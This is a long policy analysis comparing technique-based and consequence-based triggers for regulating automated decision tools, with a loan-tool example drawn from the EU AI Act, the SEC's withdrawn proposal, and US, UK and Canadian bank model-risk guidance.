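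A system's uses can change after the first assessment. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to update the assessment on a schedule and whenever a system's functions or scope change. Colorado puts duties on developers that sell a tool for consequential decisions, or that learn customers are using it for such decisions in line with its intended purpose. These provisions help less with models that have no settled use. When California's governor vetoed Senate Bill 1047, he complained that it ignored whether a model would operate in a high-risk setting, but a developer may not know this during training.

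Any list of decisions that trigger oversight will miss some harms. Colorado's act, for instance, excludes fraud prevention. If a bank wrongly freezes a customer's account after a fraud alert, the act gives her no right to an explanation, even though she may suffer more than a customer whose loan application the bank turns down.

### The assessor has an interest in the answer

The people who rate a tool's consequences usually want to use it. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive* (2024) makes the senior official in charge of the programme responsible for the impact assessment, unless the head of the department names someone else. That official may well be under pressure to launch the tool, and a lower score means fewer duties.

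Canada has some protection against officials underrating a system. Departments publish their results, so journalists and researchers can challenge a score that looks too low. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains that only a new assessment with updated information can change the impact level, so an official can't lower it by promising to carry out the safeguards it requires. But peer review depends on the impact level, so an official who underrates a system may also avoid review by the experts who would have noticed the error.

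Supporters of consequence triggers can point out that technique triggers also begin with a company's own classification, since the bank would be the first to decide whether its scorecard counts as AI. However, an outside engineer with access to the code can check whether the tool learned from data, while checking whether its output affects decisions requires finding out how loan officers behave. That is possible if the bank keeps records. If officers follow the tool's recommendation 98 times out of 100, the bank will struggle to argue that the tool merely informs them. A regulator that adopts a consequence trigger should therefore require those records from the start.

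### The SEC and the spreadsheet

The last objection is that broad tests of use cover everything, and critics have a good example. In July 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed a rule on conflicts of interest in the technology used by brokers and investment advisers. An app might, for instance, prompt customers to trade more often because the firm earns money from trading. Firms would have had to look for conflicts that put their interests ahead of the customer's, then eliminate them or neutralise their effect rather than just disclose them.

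The SEC was concerned about AI and similar methods for predicting behaviour, but it wanted a rule that would still apply as technology developed. The rule therefore covered any "analytical, technological, or computational function, algorithm, model, correlation matrix, or similar method" that a firm used with investors to predict or guide investment behaviour or results. The SEC confirmed that this could include a spreadsheet, such as one that used past links between the business cycle and market returns to recommend how investors should divide their money.

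The industry objected strongly to the SEC's proposal. The Investment Company Institute's *SEC's Anti-Tech Proposal Threatens Innovation for Investors* (2023) listed spreadsheets and retirement calculators among the basic tools firms might lose. The Investment Adviser Association (2023), whose members manage more than $35 trillion, wrote that the definition would include calculators, email and spreadsheets for financial calculations. The association knew of no SEC enforcement action or public statement alleging that such tools had harmed investors on a new scale. Two SEC commissioners also dissented. Uyeda (2023), in *Statement on the Proposals re*, thought the text might cover an abacus, and that firms would spend countless hours documenting why a desk calculator poses no conflicts of interest.

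Some of this was exaggerated. The SEC excluded tools that only inform investors, such as a web page showing an account balance, as well as back-office work and simple customer-service chatbots. It also expected less from firms with simple tools. The other dissent, *Through the Looking Glass* (Peirce, 2023), cited the SEC's estimates that such a firm would need 25 hours of work at first and 12.5 hours a year afterwards, compared with 350 and 175 for a firm with complex technology. Peirce found these figures hard to reconcile with the procedures the SEC described.

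Another, stronger criticism from the Investment Adviser Association was that the SEC's definition didn't depend on how many people a tool reached, even though the SEC justified special treatment by arguing that new technology can quickly spread a conflict of interest to many investors. Peirce made the related point that the SEC called its proposal technology neutral, but would have subjected firms to a uniquely demanding review because they used certain technologies. An adviser who gave equally self-serving advice without any such technology would have faced only the existing rules.

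The SEC never tested the rule in practice because it withdrew the proposal in June 2025. The SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025) states that any future attempt would begin with a new proposal. *SEC Withdraws 14 Rule Proposals from Its Agenda* (2025), by the compliance firm ACA Group, notes that the agency gave no explanation. The SEC dropped proposals on cybersecurity, environmental disclosure and other subjects at the same time, most of them from the previous chair's tenure. The withdrawal is therefore weak evidence that the SEC abandoned the rule because of this definition's breadth.

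Defenders of consequence triggers can fairly say that the SEC left out the consequences. Its test depended on whether a tool guided investors, regardless of how much they could lose or how many it affected. A minimum for either would have excluded most desk calculators. But a firm would then have to estimate losses before it knew whether the rule applied, and the SEC would have to decide whether to believe the estimate.

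## The case for combining the two

Few of the regimes described so far rely on only one kind of test. Canada's directive covers automated systems that make or support administrative decisions. US bank supervisors first ask whether a tool is a model, then how much depends on it. Colorado's law dropped the term "AI" but still exempts calculators.

The usual reason for combining the tests is that risk has two parts. The EU AI Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Technique helps indicate probability, and use is mostly evidence of severity, so lawmakers concerned with risk have a reason to consider both.

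High severity can make up for low probability, so the definition of risk supports weighing the two together more than it supports requiring a tool to meet both tests before anyone reviews it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a spreadsheet has a 1% chance of containing a fault that would hurt 10,000 borrowers, while a tree model has a 5% chance of containing one that would hurt 500. The expected number of people hurt is 100 for the spreadsheet and 25 for the tree model. A rule that requires review only for complex tools would skip the spreadsheet, although its expected harm is four times as high.

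### "And" or "or"

Oversight can be triggered only when a tool meets both tests, or when it meets either one. Requiring both covers fewer tools and misses a dangerous one whenever one of the tests misses it. Accepting either covers more tools, but it leads to a pointless review whenever one of the tests picks out a harmless tool. Requiring both therefore makes sense if reviews are expensive and missed tools do little damage, and accepting either makes sense if the reverse is true.

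Review is also easier to avoid if the law requires a tool to meet both tests. A company can then escape review if its tool fails just one, and it can choose whichever is easier to fail. If meeting either test triggers review, the tool has to fail both.

The order of the tests doesn't affect which tools the regime covers, but it does affect how much work the testing takes. A tool doesn't need the second test if it fails the first under "and" or passes the first under "or", so it usually makes sense to start with the test that takes less work.

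### How the EU AI Act joins the tests

The EU AI Act requires both tests for its heaviest duties. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 on high-risk systems begin with technique: before a system can be high-risk, it must be an AI system as Article 3(1) defines one, which depends mainly on whether it "infers". The Commission adds that "not every software application or automated decision-making system" falls under the Act. A system that passes this test is high-risk if it then meets the conditions of one of two routes:

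- Under Article 6(1), the system must be a product that certain EU safety laws cover, or a safety component of such a product. Those laws, listed in Annex I, cover lifts, toys, medical devices and gas appliances, among other things. They must also require a third-party conformity assessment, which is a check by an outside body before the product goes on sale.
- Under Article 6(2), the system's intended use must appear in Annex III. Duball (2026), in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, counts eight areas in that list, including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement.

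Article 6(3) then exempts some of the listed systems that pose no significant risk. A system therefore triggers oversight if it is AI and is either a regulated product or has a listed use. Regulated products must also meet a further condition.

In the loan example, the use test barely separates the four tools. Annex III covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except those used to detect fraud, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the draft guidelines treat evaluating creditworthiness and establishing a credit score as two uses. Creditworthiness is a person's ability and willingness to pay, and a credit score is a number that represents it. The language-model agent can therefore be high-risk even if it recommends approval or refusal without producing a score.

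The bank's spreadsheet is also used to judge whether an applicant can afford a loan, so it meets the use test about as well as the agent does. But the Act does not cover it, because a manager wrote its rule. If a mistyped cell caused the spreadsheet to reject everyone who pays rent weekly, the Act's high-risk duties would not protect those applicants, however many there were.

Under Article 7 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can add to the list of high-risk uses without new legislation. A new use must fall within the existing areas and pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed. The Commission has to consider how many people the harm could reach, whether they can opt out, and how easily anyone could reverse the outcome. These criteria concern consequences, and a spreadsheet could do badly on all of them, but the Commission couldn't list it because the power covers only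 AI systems.

Like Colorado's list of decisions, Annex III avoids the need to forecast harm at the start, but certain organisations must do some forecasting later. Before they start using a listed system, they must assess its effects on people's fundamental rights. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a draft template for this assessment.

The Act as a whole allows either of two grounds to trigger oversight. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the Act regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. The developer of a large language model can therefore have duties under the Act before anyone has used the model to assess a borrower's credit.

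### Two tests for a safety component

The product route includes a small example of two tests joined by "or" rather than "and". A component counts as a safety component if it performs a safety function or if its failure would endanger people or property. The European Commission describes the first test as based on intent and as giving a lot of control to the provider, the company that develops the system and decides what it is for. It describes the second as based on consequences, which leaves the provider less control.

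The Commission's example is software that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. It fails the intent test because saving energy isn't a safety function, so with that test alone the Act wouldn't treat it as a safety component. It passes the second test, and so is a safety component, if a malfunction could release carbon monoxide or cause a fire or an explosion. Software that schedules the heating around a family's habits passes neither test, since the worst result is a cold house or a high bill.

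In July 2026 the EU narrowed the definition through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026). According to the regulation, the old wording left providers unable to tell whether their systems qualified, and risked making too many systems high-risk. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Systems used solely for convenience, user assistance, better performance or similar purposes unrelated to safety don't qualify. The product route also excludes products that need outside assessment only for non-safety reasons, such as radio interference that harms nobody.

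The amendment keeps the failure test, so the gas software should still be covered. The Commission's May draft had already interpreted the old definition in nearly the same terms. The new test is narrower on paper, but it probably does more to clarify which systems are covered than to reduce their number. The other half of the product route, the requirement for outside assessment, may also be wider than companies expected. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the draft interprets this requirement broadly.

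The Omnibus changed some duties without changing the trigger. It moved the EU's machinery law to a different section of Annex I, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). AI that acts as a safety component in a factory machine can still be high-risk, but most of the duties that apply to it will come through machinery law rather than directly from the AI Act.

It also added a ban, in effect since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this and systems that foreseeably and repeatably produce such material because the provider hasn't taken reasonable precautions. This is another either-or test that covers systems whose makers intended something harmless, although the ban, like the rest of the Act, applies only to AI.

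### Later dates and unfinished guidelines

The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It postponed the duties for listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to Orrick, a system with a listed use that is already on the market in December 2027 will be covered only if someone substantially modifies it after that. A bank could therefore keep an older tree model outside the high-risk rules for years by leaving its design unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if no one modifies them.

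The delay arose partly because a combined trigger requires the Commission to explain both what counts as AI and what counts as a high-risk use. Its guidelines on high-risk systems were due on 2 February 2026, but it didn't publish the draft until 19 May. Duball reports that more than 110 European businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause, largely because guidance and technical standards were missing. The standards were late for separate reasons, so a simpler trigger wouldn't have avoided the whole delay.

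As of early December 2026, the Commission still appears not to have adopted the guidelines. It took comments until 23 July, and Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. That version will have to update at least the definition of a safety component, because the May draft quotes the one from before the amendment. Like the guidelines on the definition of AI, the final version won't be binding.

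### An invented example with 1,000 tools

Some arithmetic shows how much the choice of trigger can matter. The numbers below are invented, and no real organisation supplied them.

An organisation has 1,000 tools. Of these, 700 are simple, such as spreadsheets and fixed rules, and 300 are complex, such as machine-learning models. A lot depends on 35 of the simple tools and 90 of the complex ones, so there are 125 material tools.

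The organisation aims to give every material tool a full review. Everyone agrees on which tools are complex, but the organisation relies on a short rating from each tool's owner to decide which are material. Owners wrongly rate a fifth of the material tools as immaterial, whether simple or complex, so they report 28 of the 35 simple material tools and 72 of the 90 complex ones as material. They never overstate an immaterial tool.

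| Trigger | Ratings needed | Full reviews | Material tools reviewed, out of 125 | Material tools missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technique alone | 0 | 300 | 90 | 35 |
| Consequences alone | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 25 |
| Both required | 300 | 72 | 72 | 53 |
| Either sufficient | 700 | 328 | 118 | 7 |

If a tool is reviewed only when it uses a complex technique and could have serious consequences, owners need to rate the consequences of only their complex tools. If either condition is enough, they need to rate only the simple ones, because the complex ones get a review anyway.

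The last two rows are calculated from the first two. The technique test catches 72% of the material tools and the ratings catch 80%. Because owners understate simple and complex tools at the same rate, a rule that requires both tests catches 0.72 × 0.80 = 57.6% of the material tools. A rule that accepts either test misses only the tools that both miss, so it catches 1 − (0.28 × 0.20) = 94.4%.

Suppose a rating takes one hour and a full review takes 40. Requiring both triggers then takes 3,180 hours, using consequences alone takes 5,000, using technique alone takes 12,000, and accepting either takes 13,820. Technique alone looks poor here, since it takes more than twice as many hours as consequences alone and finds ten fewer material tools.

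The choice among the other three depends on how many hours the organisation will spend to find another material tool. Switching from "both" to consequences alone finds 28 more, at 65 hours each. Switching from consequences alone to "either" finds another 18, but at 490 hours each, mainly because reviewers must also examine 210 complex tools with minor consequences.

The organisation could reduce the hours that "either" requires by giving some tools a lighter review. It could have owners rate all 1,000 tools, fully review the 100 that they call material, and spend four hours checking the rating of each of the 228 complex tools that they call immaterial. Owners understated 18 of those 228. If the checks caught all 18 and the organisation then fully reviewed them, it would still review 118 material tools, but in 6,632 hours instead of 13,820. Four-hour checks wouldn't catch every wrong rating,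 but they would take much less time than 228 full reviews.

### How the ranking changes

If the organisation carries out every review that its trigger calls for, an "either" trigger always finds at least as many material tools as one test alone, and a "both" trigger never finds more than one test alone. This follows from the logic, whatever the numbers are. But the numbers can change which single test finds more and how large the gaps are.

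The first number to question is how often owners understate their tools' consequences. A consequence trigger alone finds more material tools than a technique trigger alone only if owners understate the consequences of fewer than 28% of material tools. If they do so for 40%, the consequence trigger finds 75 material tools and the technique trigger still finds 90. The number found by requiring both triggers falls to 54, while the number found by accepting either falls only to 111.

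Errors about technique have the opposite effect. If owners falsely report a third of the complex tools as simple, technique alone finds 60 material tools instead of 90, while consequences alone still finds 100. "Both" finds 48 instead of 72, and "either" finds 112 instead of 118. "Either" is robust to both kinds of error because one test can catch what the other misses.

The "either" trigger does badly when reviewers are scarce. Suppose that the department has time for only 100 full reviews and picks at random among the tools that its trigger covers. It would review 100 material tools under consequences alone, 72 under "both", about 36 under "either" and 30 under technique alone. A sensible department would instead start with the tools that owners had rated as material, but it would then be applying a consequence test, even if its written policy used a different trigger.

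The comparison also depends on how long each rating takes. One hour is plausible if the owner only has to tick a use on a list, as under Annex III. If the rating requires a study of who might be harmed, it could take days. Once a rating takes more than a fifth of the time needed for a full review (eight hours in this example), using consequences alone takes more time overall than using technique alone.

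Finally, the table treats a material spreadsheet and a material neural network as equally worth reviewing, which supporters of technique triggers would reject. Compared with technique alone, consequences alone misses 18 complex material tools and adds 28 simple ones. If serious faults are less than about 64% as common in the simple tools as in the complex ones (18 divided by 28), technique alone uncovers more faults, although it takes three times as many reviews. If simple tools hardly ever contain serious faults, "either" finds only slightly more faults than technique alone, and "both" finds only slightly fewer than consequences alone.

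### The questions in dispute

The example's numbers are invented, so they can't show which trigger is best. That depends on real tools and the people who run them. The example assumes everyone agrees on which tools are complex, but regulators have struggled to define a technique precisely enough to secure that agreement. It's also unclear how reliable simple tools are and how much harm they do when they fail.

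A company can avoid oversight by relabelling a complex tool as simple or by playing down what depends on it. Whether oversight should require both a complex technique and serious consequences, or only one of them, depends partly on which of these is easier to do. Impact ratings are useful only if an organisation can rank its tools with some consistency. An owner can rate a loan spreadsheet because its use is known, but the developer of a general-purpose model may be unable to foresee what people will do with it.

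## Can a technique be defined? The word "model" in bank supervision

The example with 1,000 tools assumed that everyone agreed on which of them were complex. Bank supervisors have been trying to reach that sort of agreement for decades, because they want banks to check their "models" and so have to explain which tools count. This is a favourable setting for a technique trigger, since supervisors and banks both employ specialists, deal with each other regularly and need a definition for only one industry. If they can't settle on a technical definition, lawmakers who write one for every employer and public agency will probably do worse.

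### The guidance of 2000 and 2011

In May 2000 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the US, issued guidance on validating models. Its announcement described them as "computer-based financial models", such as those used for credit scoring and valuing financial instruments (OCC, 2000). The OCC divided a model into three components: one takes in data and assumptions, one produces estimates from them, and one turns the estimates into useful business information. The OCC had seen decision-makers rely on wrong estimates, or read too much into a model's results, with serious consequences for their banks' profits and reputations. It applied the guidance to small banks that bought models from vendors as well as to the largest banks.

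The scorecard in the loan example clearly fits this description of a model. The spreadsheet also runs on a computer and deals with finance, but the announcement contains no test for whether that is enough to make it a model.

In April 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued much fuller guidance (the Federal Reserve's SR 11-7). The FDIC adopted the text almost word for word in 2017, including the three components from 2000. The guidance defined a model as any quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories, techniques and assumptions to turn data into quantitative estimates. The inputs could be partly or wholly qualitative, or consist of an expert's judgement, as long as the output was quantitative. In a footnote, the OCC and the Federal Reserve added that banks should also have rigorous controls for more qualitative approaches outside the definition,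 so even in 2011 they didn't expect it to cover everything that needed checking.

The agencies also listed possible uses of models, such as informing business decisions and measuring compliance with internal limits. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that, given these examples, readers could take the definition to cover a wide range of quantitative tools. This mattered to banks because the agencies told them to review each model at least once a year.

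Ten years later the agencies were still settling simple cases. In a 2021 statement on banks' anti-money-laundering software, they said that whether such a system is a model depends on the bank. But they said the term does not cover a stand-alone tool that flags transactions based on a single factor, or a system that adds up cash transactions across branches for a report the law requires.

### Four definitions side by side

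Regulators in three countries have since revised or adapted the 2011 definition. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which oversees the financial soundness of banks, issued *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23) in 2023. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) issued *Guideline E-23* in September 2025, to take effect on 1 May 2027. In April 2026 the US agencies replaced SR 11-7 with guidance that the Federal Reserve numbers SR 26-2.

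| | SR 11-7 (US, 2011) | SS1/23 (UK, 2023) | E-23 (Canada, 2025) | SR 26-2 (US, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a model is | "quantitative method, system, or approach" | Same as SR 11-7 | An "application" of assumptions or techniques | "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" |
| What it applies | "statistical, economic, financial, or mathematical theories, techniques, and assumptions" | Same as SR 11-7 | "theoretical, empirical, judgmental assumptions or statistical techniques, including AI/ML methods" | "statistical, economic, or financial theories" |
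| What goes in | Data, which may be qualitative or an expert's judgement | Same as SR 11-7 | Data, perhaps with assumptions | Data |
| What comes out | "quantitative estimates" | "output", quantitative or qualitative | "results" | "quantitative estimates" |
| Express exclusions | None | None | None | Simple arithmetic; rule-based software with no underlying theory; generative and agentic AI |

The UK and Canada widened the 2011 definition and the US narrowed it.

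### The UK accepts qualitative outputs

The PRA kept nearly all of the American wording but replaced "quantitative estimates" with "output", and specified that output could be qualitative. Several of the 26 responses to its consultation asked the reason for the change. The PRA explained in *PS6/23* (2023) that it wanted to include machine learning that doesn't produce a number, such as a system that recommends products to customers. It added that several other regulators had already widened their definitions in this way.

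The Building Societies Association (BSA), which represents the UK's mutually owned mortgage lenders, worried about "mission creep". Its *Model risk management principles for banks* (2022) predicted that cautious staff would list calculators and spreadsheets as models "just to be on the safe side", and that boards and outside auditors would encourage them. Small lenders would then have to gather many tools for initial review, even if few turned out to be risky. The BSA accepted that calculators and spreadsheets pose risks, but wanted lenders to manage those risks through ordinary controls on end-user computing tools.

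It suggested restoring the word "estimates" and explaining what distinguishes a true model. The distinction might be that a model is meant to represent or approximate reality, while a calculator only works out one quantity from others. On this view, a calculator goes wrong when its formula or inputs are wrong, but a model can mislead people even when its arithmetic is correct, because it misrepresents reality.

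This is a better criterion than complexity because it explains why models need validation as well as proofreading. But it may not exclude the spreadsheet in the loan example. The spreadsheet only subtracts and compares, but the manager's fixed share amounts to a claim that applicants above it would struggle to repay, which could be false even if every cell is correct.

The BSA also argued that back-testing, which compares a tool's past output with what later happened, doesn't suit a calculator because a calculator always gives the same output for the same inputs. But so does a fitted scorecard. Back-testing is possible whenever an output implies something about the future, so the bank could compare the spreadsheet's approvals with later defaults, just as it does for the scorecard.

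The PRA adopted neither change. It also kept a clause under which banks should consider applying the relevant parts of the guidance to rule-based methods that are not models but are complex and materially affect business decisions. Several respondents feared that this would extend the guidance to tools that nobody normally calls models. The PRA's examples were electronic trading systems with many interdependent components and systems for detecting financial crime.

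The clause is a small combined trigger that requires both materiality and complexity. The loan spreadsheet would be material if the bank used it for enough loans, but it would fail the complexity test. A bank that had decided the spreadsheet was not a model would therefore have no reason under this clause to reconsider.

The PRA left the definition of a model unchanged but reduced the number of firms the policy covered. It had proposed to include all banks and building societies, but the final version applies only to firms with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. The PRA said it had not finished defining the category of smaller, simpler firms, and it promised to return to the question. Still, the change removed most of the immediate problem for building societies without permission to use their own models.

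### Canada keeps its definition broad

Canadian firms asked for a narrower definition too. OSFI replied in the letter accompanying its *Guideline E-23* that it had left the definition "intentionally broad". The definition doesn't require a model to be quantitative, it mentions AI and machine learning by name, and it includes "judgmental" assumptions. The 2017 guideline covered only deposit-taking institutions, while the new one covers all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers.

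To keep the work manageable, OSFI has a firm first identify its models, then decide whether each has more than negligible inherent risk, meaning risk before any controls. Only models with more than negligible inherent risk must go into the inventory and through full governance. The firm needs a robust process for approving and tracking exemptions.

Firms asked whether they could exclude low-risk uses of generative AI, such as summarising documents with ChatGPT, from the requirements for high-risk models. OSFI left that to each firm's rating of the model in its context. It also said that its principles "do not vary based on the algorithmic approach to modeling".

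Because the definition is so broad, the technique test excludes few tools, and the risk rating determines most of how a tool is treated. The rating depends mainly on consequences, although OSFI also lists complexity and autonomy as factors. This approach can help a firm catch a simple tool with serious uses, but it creates the filtering work that the BSA feared, since somebody has to look at a tool before deciding that its risk is negligible. It also makes the regime depend heavily on how well firms rate their tools.

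### The US narrows its definition

SR 26-2 adds the word "complex" to the American definition but doesn't specify how complex a method has to be. Later in the guidance, the Federal Reserve also treats complexity as one of the things that increase a model's inherent risk. Complexity therefore affects both whether a tool is a model and how much attention the model gets.

The agencies also dropped the words "mathematical", "techniques" and "assumptions". To count as a model, a method now has to apply a statistical, economic or financial theory. The BSA had objected to the same words in the UK text, arguing that "mathematical techniques" or "assumptions" on their own could make simple calculators count as models.

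The agencies also expressly excluded simple arithmetic calculations, "such as those found within spreadsheets", and rule-based software if no statistical, economic or financial theory underpins its design or use. Whether the second exclusion applies may depend on where a single number came from. Suppose two banks use identical software to refuse anyone whose repayments would exceed 40% of the income left after rent. One bank's manager chose 40% because it seemed prudent, while the other's took it from a statistical study of past defaults. Only the second bank's rule has a statistical theory behind it, though that bank could probably still rely on the exclusion for arithmetic. The EU's definition of AI has a similar difficulty because it too depends on where a system's rules came from.

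The agencies cited fifteen years of supervisory experience, feedback from the industry and advances in modelling as general reasons for the revision, but they didn't justify each change of wording. Sullivan & Cromwell infers that they wanted to reduce the number of systems covered and to help banks that were unsure whether a tool triggered the full set of expectations. The agencies didn't ask for public comments before adopting the text, so there is no record like the British and Canadian ones of who asked for what.

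The OCC wanted to reduce the burden on banks in this period, among other aims. FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks* describes an earlier bulletin in which the OCC told community banks they didn't have to validate their models every year. The OCC called that bulletin the first step in a broader review for banks of all sizes.

The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although it may also matter to a smaller bank that uses many complex models or does unusual business. The 2011 text had no such figure, and the FDIC's 2017 version used $1 billion. According to Sullivan & Cromwell, the $30 billion figure appears to match the line below which the OCC treats a bank as a community bank. If so, the figure comes from how the OCC organises its work, not from a measurement of model risk.

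Meeting the definition has fewer consequences than it used to. Both versions are formally non-binding, but the agencies tied many provisions of the 2011 text to "supervisory expectations". The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule. In 2026 the agencies said that supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from the guidance, though they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices.

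The guidance also aims to prevent a narrower range of harm. The 2011 text described model risk as the potential for adverse consequences, including damage to a bank's reputation. The 2026 text refers to adverse financial consequences, and its examples are losses, reporting errors and bad management decisions. This definition barely covers harm to a person wrongly refused a loan, unless the mistake costs the bank money. Canada's guideline also defines model risk by its effect on the institution, but it includes customer impact among the factors for rating a model.

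### Generative and agentic AI

The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI in a footnote because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". That is a reason to doubt whether the guidance would fit them or stay current, not a finding that their risks are low. OSFI drew the opposite conclusion from the same pace of change. It included AI in its definition of a model and warned that rapidly progressing technologies such as AI can make model risk worse.

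The Federal Reserve still expects a bank's general risk management to cover the excluded tools, including spreadsheets and language-model agents. But the guidance doesn't include a way to decide which of them need strong controls and which need none.

Critics disagreed about how much that matters. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, accepted that rapid progress made definitive guidance impractical but stressed that banks still had to face the risks. The opinion piece in American Banker was more critical. It agreed that rules written for statistical models fit language models badly and that applying them rigidly was slowing careful use of the technology, but it warned against removing a framework without replacing it. Under SR 11-7, each model had a named owner and an independent validator. When several agents work together, one agent's output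 becomes the next one's input, and a mistake can spread through the whole process without anyone being responsible for it.

Despite the exclusion, supervisors were asking about AI in routine examinations by June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026) reports that in September, state attorneys general urged Congress to move in the opposite direction from the banking agencies.

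The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the April guidance, said the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" about model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. As of early December 2026, more than seven months later, there is no sign that they have done so.

Instead, the OCC acted on its own and published a framework for its examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), on 4 November 2026. "Super intelligence" is the OCC's new name for AI, taken from a recent executive order. The OCC (2026) defines the term as the technologies that a federal statute calls artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". Examiners can't inspect a tool for promise, so they still have to rely on the older statutory definition.

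The framework covers lending decisions and mainly concerns the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out. Once a system is in scope, the OCC suggests classifying its risk by the potential consequences of failure, how much authority the bank gives it, and how closely people oversee it, rather than by its technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rule-based agent with authority to initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

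The OCC's April guidance excludes rule-based software that has no theory behind it, yet within seven months the OCC used such software to illustrate high risk in its November framework. The two documents don't strictly contradict each other, because the November framework is about systems that act on a bank's behalf and the April guidance is about methods that produce estimates. But the example suggests that the OCC considers consequences a better guide to risk than technique, at least for agents.

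Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the framework sets no supervisory expectations or enforceable requirements, but shows banks what examiners may consider, including how an error would affect customers and whether the bank could reverse it.

### The four loan tools under each definition

The table below applies each definition to the four loan tools. It assumes the bank is in scope, meaning it has permission to use internal models (in the UK) or more than $30 billion in assets (in the US). The entries are interpretations of the four texts, and no regulator has ruled on the example.

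| Tool | SR 11-7 (US, 2011) | SS1/23 (UK, 2023) | E-23 (Canada, 2025) | SR 26-2 (US, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet with a fixed limit | Uncertain | Uncertain | Probably a model | Excluded |
| Logistic regression scorecard | Model | Model | Model | Model |
| Decision-tree model | Model | Model | Model | Model |
| Language-model agent | Uncertain | Probably a model | Model | Excluded |

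It is unclear whether the spreadsheet is a model under SR 11-7. The manager's fixed share is an assumption, and the text accepted expert judgement as an input, which both suggest that it is. But the income left after rent is more a calculation than an estimate, and "refuse" is not a quantity. The UK definition removes the problem with the output because it allows qualitative outputs, which can include a refusal. The bank would still have to decide whether subtracting rent from income counts as applying a mathematical technique. The BSA feared that the definition would be read this way, and the wording doesn't rule it out.

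Canada's phrase "judgmental assumptions" describes the manager's choice quite well. Some doubt remains because OSFI says that one component of a model "identifies relationships between inputs", but the spreadsheet applies a relationship the manager had already chosen. If the spreadsheet is a model, it would go into the inventory, because the bank could hardly call its risk negligible while using it to decide on consumer loans.

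The scorecard is in scope everywhere. The Federal Reserve states that the principles in SR 26-2 apply to traditional statistical models, even though a lawyer might argue that multiplying a few facts by their weights isn't "complex" enough to qualify. It says they also apply to AI models that are neither generative nor agentic, which covers the decision trees.

It is unclear whether the agent is a model under SR 11-7, because it produces a written recommendation and the definition requires a quantitative estimate. If the bank told the agent to add a probability of default to each recommendation, the case for calling it a model would be stronger, even with no other change. The UK definition doesn't have this problem, and the PRA widened it with this sort of output in mind. It is slightly less clear whether the whole agent is a "quantitative method", since it also includes ordinary software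 for opening documents and carrying out steps. In Canada the agent is clearly a model, because the definition mentions AI and machine learning.

Under SR 26-2, the simplest of the four tools, the spreadsheet, and the newest, the agent, fall outside the guidance, while the two in the middle remain. A test of complexity alone would exclude the spreadsheet but keep the agent. A bank that replaces its scorecard with either the spreadsheet or the agent therefore leaves the guidance without relabelling anything, even though the agent is harder to check than the scorecard.

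### Burden, policy and risk

This history gives some support to technique triggers. The scorecard and the decision trees count as models in every column of the table. The central wording of SR 11-7 lasted fifteen years in the US, and the UK copied most of it. The three components from 2000 reappear, with small changes, in Canada's 2025 guideline. The definition of "model" therefore has a much better record than the attempts to define AI in Weitzel's survey.

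But the task is easier in banking. A bank that is unsure about a tool can ask a supervisor who already knows its business, and the definition only has to work for staff whose job is to build or check models. An employer reading a statute on hiring software has neither advantage. The wording may have lasted partly because banks could interpret it differently. In 2021 the agencies said that whether an anti-money-laundering system counts as a model depends on the bank, which accepts that two banks might classify similar software differently.

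The disagreements are about the simplest and newest tools. Canada's definition, issued in September 2025, covers the agent and probably the spreadsheet, while the American one, issued seven months later, excludes both. Differences in technology don't explain this. Regulators in both countries knew about spreadsheets and language models, and their banks are very unlikely to have used such different tools or faced such different risks.

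Canadian firms have to identify and rate many tools, which takes work even when a tool turns out to be harmless. American banks avoid that work, but they may never examine a dangerous tool that doesn't meet the definition of a model. Canada's approach works if firms rate their tools honestly, and the American approach works if banks' general risk management covers the tools the definition leaves out. Either could be reasonable, and the choice depends partly on how much work a regulator is willing to require of firms.

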